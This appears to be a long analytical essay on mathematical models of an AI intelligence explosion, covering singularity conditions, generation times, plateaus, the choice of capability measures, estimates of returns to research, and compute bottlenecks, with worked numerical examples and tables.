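*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents the original model, which also includes money. It assumes that human computer scientists double computing power per dollar every four years, and that progress speeds up in proportion to the size of the research community. A fixed sum is spent each year on additional AI researchers, who get cheaper as computing improves. If a year's spending could buy, at starting prices, an AI workforce as large as the human one, *A* reaches infinity in about 4.6 years.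 With a tenth of the money it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because cheaper computing makes up for most of the missing money.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations were breaking down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, since past price declines had required radically new technology several times. He instead predicted that the research community would become at least 100 times as large within those 11 years.

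In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how far he could weaken his assumptions and still get a singularity. He began with a model in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, but called this "surely too optimistic" because new ideas often replace old ones instead of adding to them. He then assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, so total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. To his surprise, this model still produced a singularity. The singularity disappeared only when total computing power grew in proportion to knowledge, which gives exponential growth.

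Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined the range between those two cases. With *k* and the starting level both set to 1, growth reaches infinity at time 1 when the exponent *p* is 2, at time 10 when it is 1.1, and at time 100 when it is 1.01. The singularity moves later as *p* falls towards 1, but disappears only when *p* reaches 1.

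The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation that lies between the exponential and all of these hyperbolas. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he makes the speed of progress depend on *A* log *A*, where the logarithm represents a network effect. If each of *n* people in a network gains a benefit proportional to log *n*, the network's total value is proportional to *n* log *n*. The equation's solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. For example, if *A* starts at 10 and its number of zeros doubles every year, it grows to 100, 10,000, 100 million and then 10 million billion.

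Kurzweil had two reasons for this choice. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thought the record of computing already showed a double exponential, with doubling times falling from three years to one over the twentieth century. The first reason supports the choice less than it seems to, because an equation that avoids infinity can still become physically impossible almost as quickly as one that reaches it. In the example above, *A* passes the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80, within seven years.

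### A general test for infinity

Ord replaces kA^p with any function f(A) and works out when the curve has a singularity. At level *A* the speed is f(A), so climbing a very small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb through every level is the sum of these:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, *A* goes to infinity at that date; otherwise it never does, however steep the curve becomes. The function must also stay above zero, since growth would otherwise stop.

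The test is easier to picture as a sum of doubling times, which is finite only if there is a singularity. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so the sum is infinite. At *p* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the sum is only twice the first doubling time. With *A* log *A*, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and their sum grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 doublings to pass 10. Growth with *A* log *A* is therefore super-exponential without a singularity. If the logarithm is squared, the doubling times shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, so there is a singularity again.

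A growth rate can rise forever without the quantity reaching infinity at any finite date. The usual equation excludes this possibility because its super-exponential curves are all hyperbolas, but Ord gives an example. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure is about 310 times its starting level after a year. In a smooth version of this pattern, *A* grows as e^(0.05t²), with *t* in months, which is finite at every date.

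Few differential equations produce growth between exponential and singular. Ord admits that even a little duplicated research, or a little extra difficulty in finding ideas, could push progress out of this narrow range. Such growth is less rare once the equation includes the time each improvement takes.

### Why the length of the loop matters

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore increases *A* in steps, adding f(A) after each round of the loop.

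If f(A) is *A*² and *A* starts at 1, successive rounds take it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The differential equation with the same function goes to infinity at time 1, but the stepwise version always stays finite, because at any point it has gone through a finite number of rounds that each add a finite amount. Even so, if a round takes a month, *A* has more than 800 digits after a year.

To reach infinity, the loop must complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so its generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the first round takes a month and later ones take ½, ⅓, ¼ of a month and so on, the total grows without limit. If the later ones take ½, ¼, ⅛ of a month and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two months.

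Ord's theorem states that a loop of this kind has a singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains in *A* add up to more than any finite number.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds happen by any date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make *A* infinite. If the gains have a finite total, *A* stays below some level even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and *A* passes every level by then.

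Two of Ord's examples show that easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In the first loop, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a month and multiplies *A* by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the total time is infinite. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, yet there is a singularity because the slightly higher power makes the total time finite.

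The same two loops give a good reason not to make too much of the distinction. If *A* starts at 1 in both, it reaches a number with 620 digits in a little over two months in the loop without a singularity. In the other loop, *A* takes more than eight years to reach infinity, and after 50 months it has risen by only about 69. The explosion without a singularity would be much more alarming to live through. A singularity describes what happens to a curve if growth continues without limit, while most forecasts concern the next tenfold or thousandfold gain.

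Generation time limits how quickly gains can compound, so it is useful even to a forecaster who doesn't care whether growth becomes infinite. Burtsev reaches a similar result with a different equation, in which improvements feed back into development after a fixed delay. If his reproduction number is 1.5, a small extra gain in capability can grow by at most half in each development cycle. More chips and researchers bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback can raise the limit.

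### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of loop probably has some minimum duration. The path he considers plausible therefore has four phases: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as the loop shortens, exponential growth at machine speed, and a plateau.

Suppose each round of the loop improves *A* by 50%. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If the rounds kept getting shorter at this rate, *A* would reach infinity after ten years. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The loop reaches this floor after 24 rounds, a little over nine years in, when *A* is about 17,000 times its starting level. From then on, it completes a round every month and *A* grows about 130-fold a year. At the ten-year mark, *A* is about 650,000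 times its starting level.

A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the first eight years would have predicted the acceleration well, but not when it would end. The growth rate follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, so no simple super-exponential formula fits the whole second phase. The growth curve in the machine-speed phase depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain. If each round added the same fixed amount, *A* would grow linearly once the loop stopped getting shorter.

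The standard way to add a ceiling is to subtract a term that starts small and grows faster than the other terms. In the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, the ceiling is *K*. When *A* is at 1% of the ceiling, the subtracted term slows growth by only 1%, so the curve looks exponential. At 50% of the ceiling, it halves the growth rate. Early measurements therefore contain very little information about where the ceiling is.

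Several things could set the growth curve's upper limit. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could not predict chaotic systems far ahead and could lose a game from a bad enough position. A given amount of energy and matter can also support only so much intelligence. Expanding to other stars would raise the total only slowly because, as Sandberg points out, the volume of space within reach grows at most as the cube of time.

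Growth might well stop long before this. Silicon chips and neural networks may reach their limits far short of the best possible computers and algorithms. Training data may contain too little about some skills, particularly those people cannot easily put into words. The first AI to start the process might also have flaws that stall it early.

Some of these ceilings are temporary, so a plateau that looks final may be followed by another burst of growth. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as developers use up the possibilities of one approach, until the feedback is too weak to sustain itself and the explosion ends. A new architecture can then raise the ceiling and start another explosion.

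In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues likewise expect growth to slow into an S-curve well before any singularity, but they consider it unknown at what point this would happen. The possible causes they list include running out of data, rising costs, harder research and a lack of reliable ways to evaluate superhuman systems.

When *p* is well above 1, the height of the ceiling has little effect on the date when it interrupts the curve. In the case with *p* = 2 in the table above, a ceiling at about a thousand times today's level and one at about a million times both interrupt the curve around month 13. The height still greatly affects what the resulting AI can do.

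### How the choice of measure changes the curve

So far *A* has been a number everyone agrees on, but AI capability has no natural scale. Chess is the standard example. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, plotted computer chess ratings since the 1980s and found that they rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. It called the Elo rating "the natural measure" of skill and used the result to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

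The objection to Thorstad's chess evidence also applies here, because a linear rise in Elo ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description of chess progress is better.

Taking a logarithm can also hide acceleration. In the example with monthly growth of 10%, 20% and 30%, *A* grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm grows only as the square of time. If *A* has a singularity, meaning that it goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too, and Ord's test gives the same answer for both. Forecasters can therefore agree on whether a measure has a singularity even if they disagree about whether to use its logarithm.

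However, some measures go to infinity even when the underlying improvement is steady. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is probably one of them. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* finds that success rates fall with task length roughly as they would if each task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the task. If an agent has a 4% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, its time horizon is 17 hours. If developers reduce that chance by one percentage point a year, the horizon rises to 23 hours, then 34, then 69, and becomes infinite in the fourth year.

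This would look like an explosion on a chart of time horizons, but on a chart of reliability it is a straight line from 96% to 100%. Ord compares it to the edge of a black hole, where physicists' first equations went to infinity only because of the coordinates they had chosen. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

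The definition of a time horizon can change the apparent growth curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI success rates with people's actual success rates, which are also imperfect on long tasks, instead of with a fixed target such as 50%. It finds stronger support for growth towards infinity on this human-relative measure than on METR's. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon on this measure, even if both failed most of the longest tasks.

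Efficiency, the usual choice for *A*, has a similar weakness. Ord points out that even with unlimited computing power, today's training methods might not produce good results in areas where answers can't be checked automatically. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, but say that capabilities could be growing linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between. Using a steep efficiency forecast to predict what AI can do therefore requires a separate argument linking efficiency to capabilities.

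### What measurements can and cannot settle

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out that a process is heading for a singularity, unless the forecaster assumes the form of the equation. The integral test covers every level of *A* up to infinity, most of which nobody can measure. Progress could follow *p* = 2 up to a thousandfold gain and then continue as an ordinary exponential. It could also follow *p* = 0.9 over the same range, appear to be fading, and then switch to *p* = 1.1 after a breakthrough.

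The problem is just as serious for finite forecasts. After three months of growth at 10%, 20% and 30%, several futures are still open:

| From the fourth month | Total growth after a year |
|---|---|
| The rate falls by ten points a month until growth stops | 2.3-fold |
| The rate stays at 30% | 18-fold |
| The rate keeps rising by ten points a month | 310-fold |
| *A* follows the equation with *p* = 2 | Infinite before the end of month 7 |

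More data would help, but measurements of AI are noisy. With the starting pace used earlier, the first doubling comes only nine days sooner at *p* = 1.1 than at *p* = 1. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the uncertainty in its time horizons is often a factor of two in each direction, which is far too large to distinguish the two exponents over one doubling.

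Researchers have fitted different curves to METR's results. METR found an exponential trend, and other forecasters have proposed a super-exponential one. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve, mainly to estimate where growth begins to slow, but states that a plateau is not certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several curves and concludes that forecasts depend heavily on which curve is used, and that the data provide little basis for choosing one.

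Ord still treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests checking whether the exponent is rising or falling, which requires more than one estimate.

Direct measurements of the loop would be more useful than another curve fitted to the same benchmark scores. Ord proposes that leading developers report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the stage of post-training that uses automatically checked answers. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking both the gain from each generation and how long it took, since a bigger gain need not make the next generation shorter. If the gains hold steady while the generations get shorter, growth is speeding up. If the generations stop getting shorter, the machine-speed phase may have begun. Genewein and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually find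 "recursive improvement scaling laws" for predicting where a loop will level off from early measurements, but nobody has them yet.

A forecaster can also choose a target that depends less on the equation. With the starting pace in the table, a tenfold gain takes a fairly similar time under each exponent: 2.5 years at *p* = 1, 2.2 years at 1.1 and 1.5 years at 1.5. The times for a thousandfold gain differ more, at 7.5, 5.4 and 2.1 years, and the times to reach infinity differ more still. Someone who gives the three exponents probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% can forecast a 20% chance of a thousandfold gain within three years and a 50% chance within six. Later events could show this forecast to be wrong, and making it requires no opinion about singularities.

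The speed of progress can matter more than the shape of its curve. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times faster without changing the curve's shape. This would produce a decade of progress every year, with no super-exponential growth.

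## Estimating whether research gains outrun diminishing returns

The exponent *p* is hard to guess directly because it combines two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the supply of researchers, but each improvement takes more research than the last. Economists have studied the second effect in many industries, and we can calculate *p* from their standard equation for research.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

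The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. As Ord writes it:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, and is normally at most 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is ½, doubling them speeds up progress by only 41%, because some of them try the same ideas or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve.

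With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows for any β above zero, and steady growth requires more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, provides the general evidence for this. Chan and colleagues cite it for the finding that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed substantially more research labour over time to maintain the same rate of progress.

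Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour, *L*, is the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, *A*, so *L* = *CA*. Chan and colleagues estimate that this labour would equal at least millions of researchers. They start from OpenAI's chips, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the daily output by the tokens used gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

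More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so this workforce could grow extremely fast. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If better software accounted for all of this, the AI workforce would take between eight months and a little over two years to grow 100-fold. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, so the true time would be longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

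Putting *CA* in place of *L* in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the amount of computing power is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the familiar form kA^p with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, which researchers usually write as *r* = λ/β and call the returns to research effort. In a fully automated loop, growth accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

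The ratio determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but the pace also depends on β, since *p* can be written as 1 + β(*r* − 1). If *r* is 1.5, then *p* is 1.5 when β is 1, but only 1.1 when β is 0.2. With an initial doubling time of nine months, the equation goes to infinity after 2.2 years in the first case and 10.8 years in the second.

The derivation treats *A* as efficiency, so it describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and not really an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Chan and colleagues show that the same equation can cover more capable systems, but only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.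 Even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would be worth more than the equation implies.

### Fading and accelerating loops

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with an example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and its first two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the two researchers need three months to write the six, and the four who follow need 4.5 months to write the 18. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

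Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers write them in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, at which point the equation's output goes to infinity. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of papers needed for each doubling triples each time in the first case (*r* is about 0.6), outpacing the workforce, while it rises by only half in the second (*r* is about 1.7).

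An *r* below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can still be very fast at first. Forethought considers a case in which *r* is 0.7 and full automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in just under a year before progress becomes much slower. With an *r* of 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

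### Estimating the ratio from history

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ or β. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to L^λ/A^β. If this rate has stayed constant while the number of researchers has grown, the extra people must have exactly made up for the increasing difficulty. This implies that:

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

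For example, if efficiency doubles three times while research input doubles twice, *r* is 1.5. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume both triple every year, so *r* is 1.

In image recognition, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field. According to Forethought, its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

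*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several such estimates and adds one of 1.07. The others come from Forethought's report *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

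| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several areas of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the measured range for language models is entirely above it. That range probably deserves the most weight, because language models are the field closest to today's leading systems. Ho and Whitfill also studied reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Their 90% interval for that field runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with progress either fading quickly or accelerating explosively. The estimates for computer vision describe the history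 of a single field, so they do not independently confirm each other.

Forethought's range depends heavily on judgement. It starts from measured efficiency gains, then allows for up to a doubling of *r* because those measurements leave out post-training and other improvements that multiply the gains. It allows for another possible doubling because AI also gains new abilities. This gives a range of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of hardware stays fixed, which is the relevant case for a software intelligence explosion. In proportional terms, that range extends equally far above and below 1.

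### Why the estimates disagree

One reason *r* is hard to estimate is that nobody has a good measure of research input. Ho and Whitfill count the number of different people who have published papers in a field, which leaves out contributions from neighbouring fields and doesn't measure how much each author did. Counting only the staff of leading AI companies also leaves people out, since those companies use ideas from universities. Chan and colleagues point out that omitting some researchers is harmless if their numbers grow at the same rate as everyone else's, but otherwise the estimate of *r* is wrong.

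Computing power is even harder to account for. If efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every year, dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an *r* of 1.33. But the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, and researchers use many of those chips for experiments. If chips were the input that mattered, *r* would be only 0.78. Cunningham and colleagues propose weighting each input by its share of research spending, but AI companies do not publish those shares.

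The old measures of research input may also no longer work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A count of human staff would not include this growth. If a large new supply of AI labour contributed to recent progress, dividing that progress by the growth in staff would overestimate *r*.

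The most serious problem is that efficiency gains may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a gain of about 6,930-fold in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli, a factor of some 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. Only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones.

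Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which an algorithm's efficiency is useful only up to the amount of training compute available. Say a company has 100 units of compute. If it raises efficiency from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If it then raises efficiency to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until the company gets more compute. Historical data from a period of rapid compute growth would show steady returns to research, but a forecast based on them would be badly wrong for a loop on fixed hardware.

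Real AI development is probably less extreme, but the bias is in the same direction. New hardware may have kept opening up easy improvements that nobody had needed to look for at smaller scales. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Estimates of *r* from the past decade are therefore more likely too high than too low for fixed hardware, though omitted gains, such as those from post-training, could offset this.

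Another difficulty is that the published estimates for AI research mostly measure training costs, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for the two.

### How fast algorithms are improving

In these forecasts, the growth rate of efficiency is the numerator of *r* and also sets the starting speed of the loop.

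Researchers usually cannot observe algorithmic progress directly. They estimate how much more capable models have become, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Their estimate covers pre-training, as do those of Gundlach and colleagues. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), and Ho, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), try to include the rest of the development process. Chan and colleagues take their starting speed from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, which compared models across many tests.

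The last column below shows what *r* would be if research input tripled every year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 20 months | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 8 months | 1.0 |
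| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 7 months | 1.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6.3-fold | 4.5 months | 1.7 |
| Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.1 |

With the same figure for research input, *r* can be well below 1 or well above it, depending on which efficiency estimate is used. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and different parts of the development process. Each estimate is also uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put the doubling time at about eight months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

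The newest models are harder still to assess because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain. If outsiders overestimate a model's compute, they attribute too little of its improvement to algorithms, and the reverse if they underestimate it. If they have overestimated compute by more for newer models than for older ones, algorithms have been improving faster than they estimate. *r* would then be higher only if research input had not also grown faster than estimated.

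The value of *r* also affects whether onset (c), acceleration with people and compute fixed, has already happened. Cunningham and colleagues assume an *r* of 1, which gives a threshold of a 15% gain in research productivity per point on Epoch's index, compared with an actual gain of about 9%. If *r* were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and onset (c) would already have happened. This is weak evidence that it has, because the 9% relies on Anthropic employees' reports that AI makes them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, and because the two estimates of *r* measure research input differently. Still, the conclusion that onset (c) has not happened yet depends on the value of *r*, which nobody knows well.

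### From the ratio to a date

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaging the central estimates for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and *p* is 1.39. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling in their example takes 76% as long as the last.

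For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and start with one of 4.5 months:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas duplicated effort would make the speed less than double. Tadepalli notes that growth data can identify the ratio of λ to β directly, but not the two exponents separately. Reducing λ to 1 while keeping the ratio at 1.39 lowers β to 0.72 and λ − β to 0.28. The table shows how much the result depends on this one number when the first doubling always takes 4.5 months.

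| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency gain in the first year | Growth ten times faster | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% | 13-fold | 17 months | 19 months |
| 0.28 | 82% | 9.7-fold | 23 months | 26 months |
| 0.1 | 93% | 7.2-fold | 60 months | 67 months |
| 0 | 100% | 6.3-fold | Never | Never |
| −0.1 | 107% | 5.8-fold | Never | Never |

A value of 0.1 produces explosive growth and a value of −0.1 produces growth that fades, but the first-year gains are similar, at 7.2-fold and 5.8-fold respectively. No published estimate is precise enough to distinguish the two cases.

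A low but positive λ − β also requires the equation to hold over a much wider range of efficiency. For growth to become ten times faster, efficiency must rise about 370-fold if λ − β is 0.39, but ten-billion-fold if it is 0.1. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. If software has room to improve a millionfold, for example, growth could become ten times faster in the 0.39 case but not in the 0.1 case. A value only slightly above zero might therefore never produce anything that people would call an explosion.

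The starting speed has a simpler effect, since every time in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. Growth becomes ten times faster after about 30 months if the first doubling takes eight months instead of 4.5, and after less than four months if it takes one. Forethought considers a first doubling of one or two months plausible, because full automation would suddenly add a huge number of researchers. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts at today's pace, without any such jump, so it is conservative in this respect.

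The calculation assumes that λ and β stay constant and that nothing else holds up progress. Economists have tested equations of this kind mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, but the calculation applies one to growth of several hundred per cent and more. Chan and colleagues warn that it may not generalise to such large amounts of research labour. The 17-month figure is best read as the result of one set of central estimates, with no probability attached.

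Davidson and Houlden combine a range of values for *r* with guesses about the initial speedup from full automation and the distance to the limits of software. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent overall pace, which includes growth in compute. The estimates are more useful than a single date because they include both the chance that *r* is below 1 and the chance that software soon reaches its limits. However, weaknesses in the data on *r* also make these estimates less reliable.

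### Why better evidence probably requires experiments

Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate depends on data and assumptions that are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve them. The main problem is that researchers, compute and AI assistance have all grown together, so even a long and accurate historical record might not show which of them caused the progress.

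Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies separate the effects of labour and compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. If teams with twice the labour and the same compute made progress 41% faster, λ would be about ½ at that level of compute. If they progressed no faster, λ would be close to zero, and a much larger AI workforce would be of little use without more chips.

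Such experiments would be expensive, since a fair test would need many teams and a lot of compute. AI systems could replace some of the human labour, which would make the test cheaper and closer to the situation forecasters care about. Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who regularly divide budgets between researchers and compute.

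Measuring β would take longer. A company could keep a team's compute fixed and record how much work each doubling of efficiency required. If the work rose by half each time, as in Forethought's accelerating example, that would be direct evidence for an *r* above 1 on fixed hardware. The result would apply only to the improvements the team had tested, and the team would find the easy ones first.

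## Checking what could hold the loop back

Even if *r* is above 1 and the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, other bottlenecks could slow the loop. A million AI researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for chips, for people to judge every result, or for each new model to finish three months of training.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of one input matters only if the others can't make up for it. Much of the dispute is therefore about how replaceable each input is.

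### Compute for experiments

A team looking for the best settings for a new training method could try 100 settings at random, or think harder and try only the ten most promising. To that extent, research labour is a *substitute* for compute. But if the only way to learn whether the method works on a huge model is to train one, more thought can't replace the compute. Labour and compute are then *complements*, meaning that progress needs both.

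Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions. If compute *K* and labour *L* have equal weight, a standard formula for research output *F* is:

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input, then adds researchers without adding chips. The table shows its output as a multiple of its original output.

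| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add a formula of this kind to the standard equation for research. If σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires the familiar *r* above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, it requires an *r* above 2. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

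To estimate σ, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company should use much more compute per employee if it can easily substitute one for the other, and keep the ratio the same if it needs them in fixed proportions.

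The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, meaning that companies used about 2.58% more compute per employee for every 1% rise in the cost of staff relative to compute. This would make labour and compute strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

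The two estimates differ so much because raw compute became much cheaper relative to staff, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. In both versions, companies shifted their spending away from staff. If raw compute is the right measure, they bought more of something that had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute and staff are substitutes. If frontier-sized experiments are the right measure, they spent more on something whose price had risen faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with staff.

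If research needs frontier-sized experiments, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them. An algorithm that gets twice as much from each chip makes experiments more powerful, but it makes the frontier model more powerful by the same factor, so each experiment at the new frontier takes as many chips as before.

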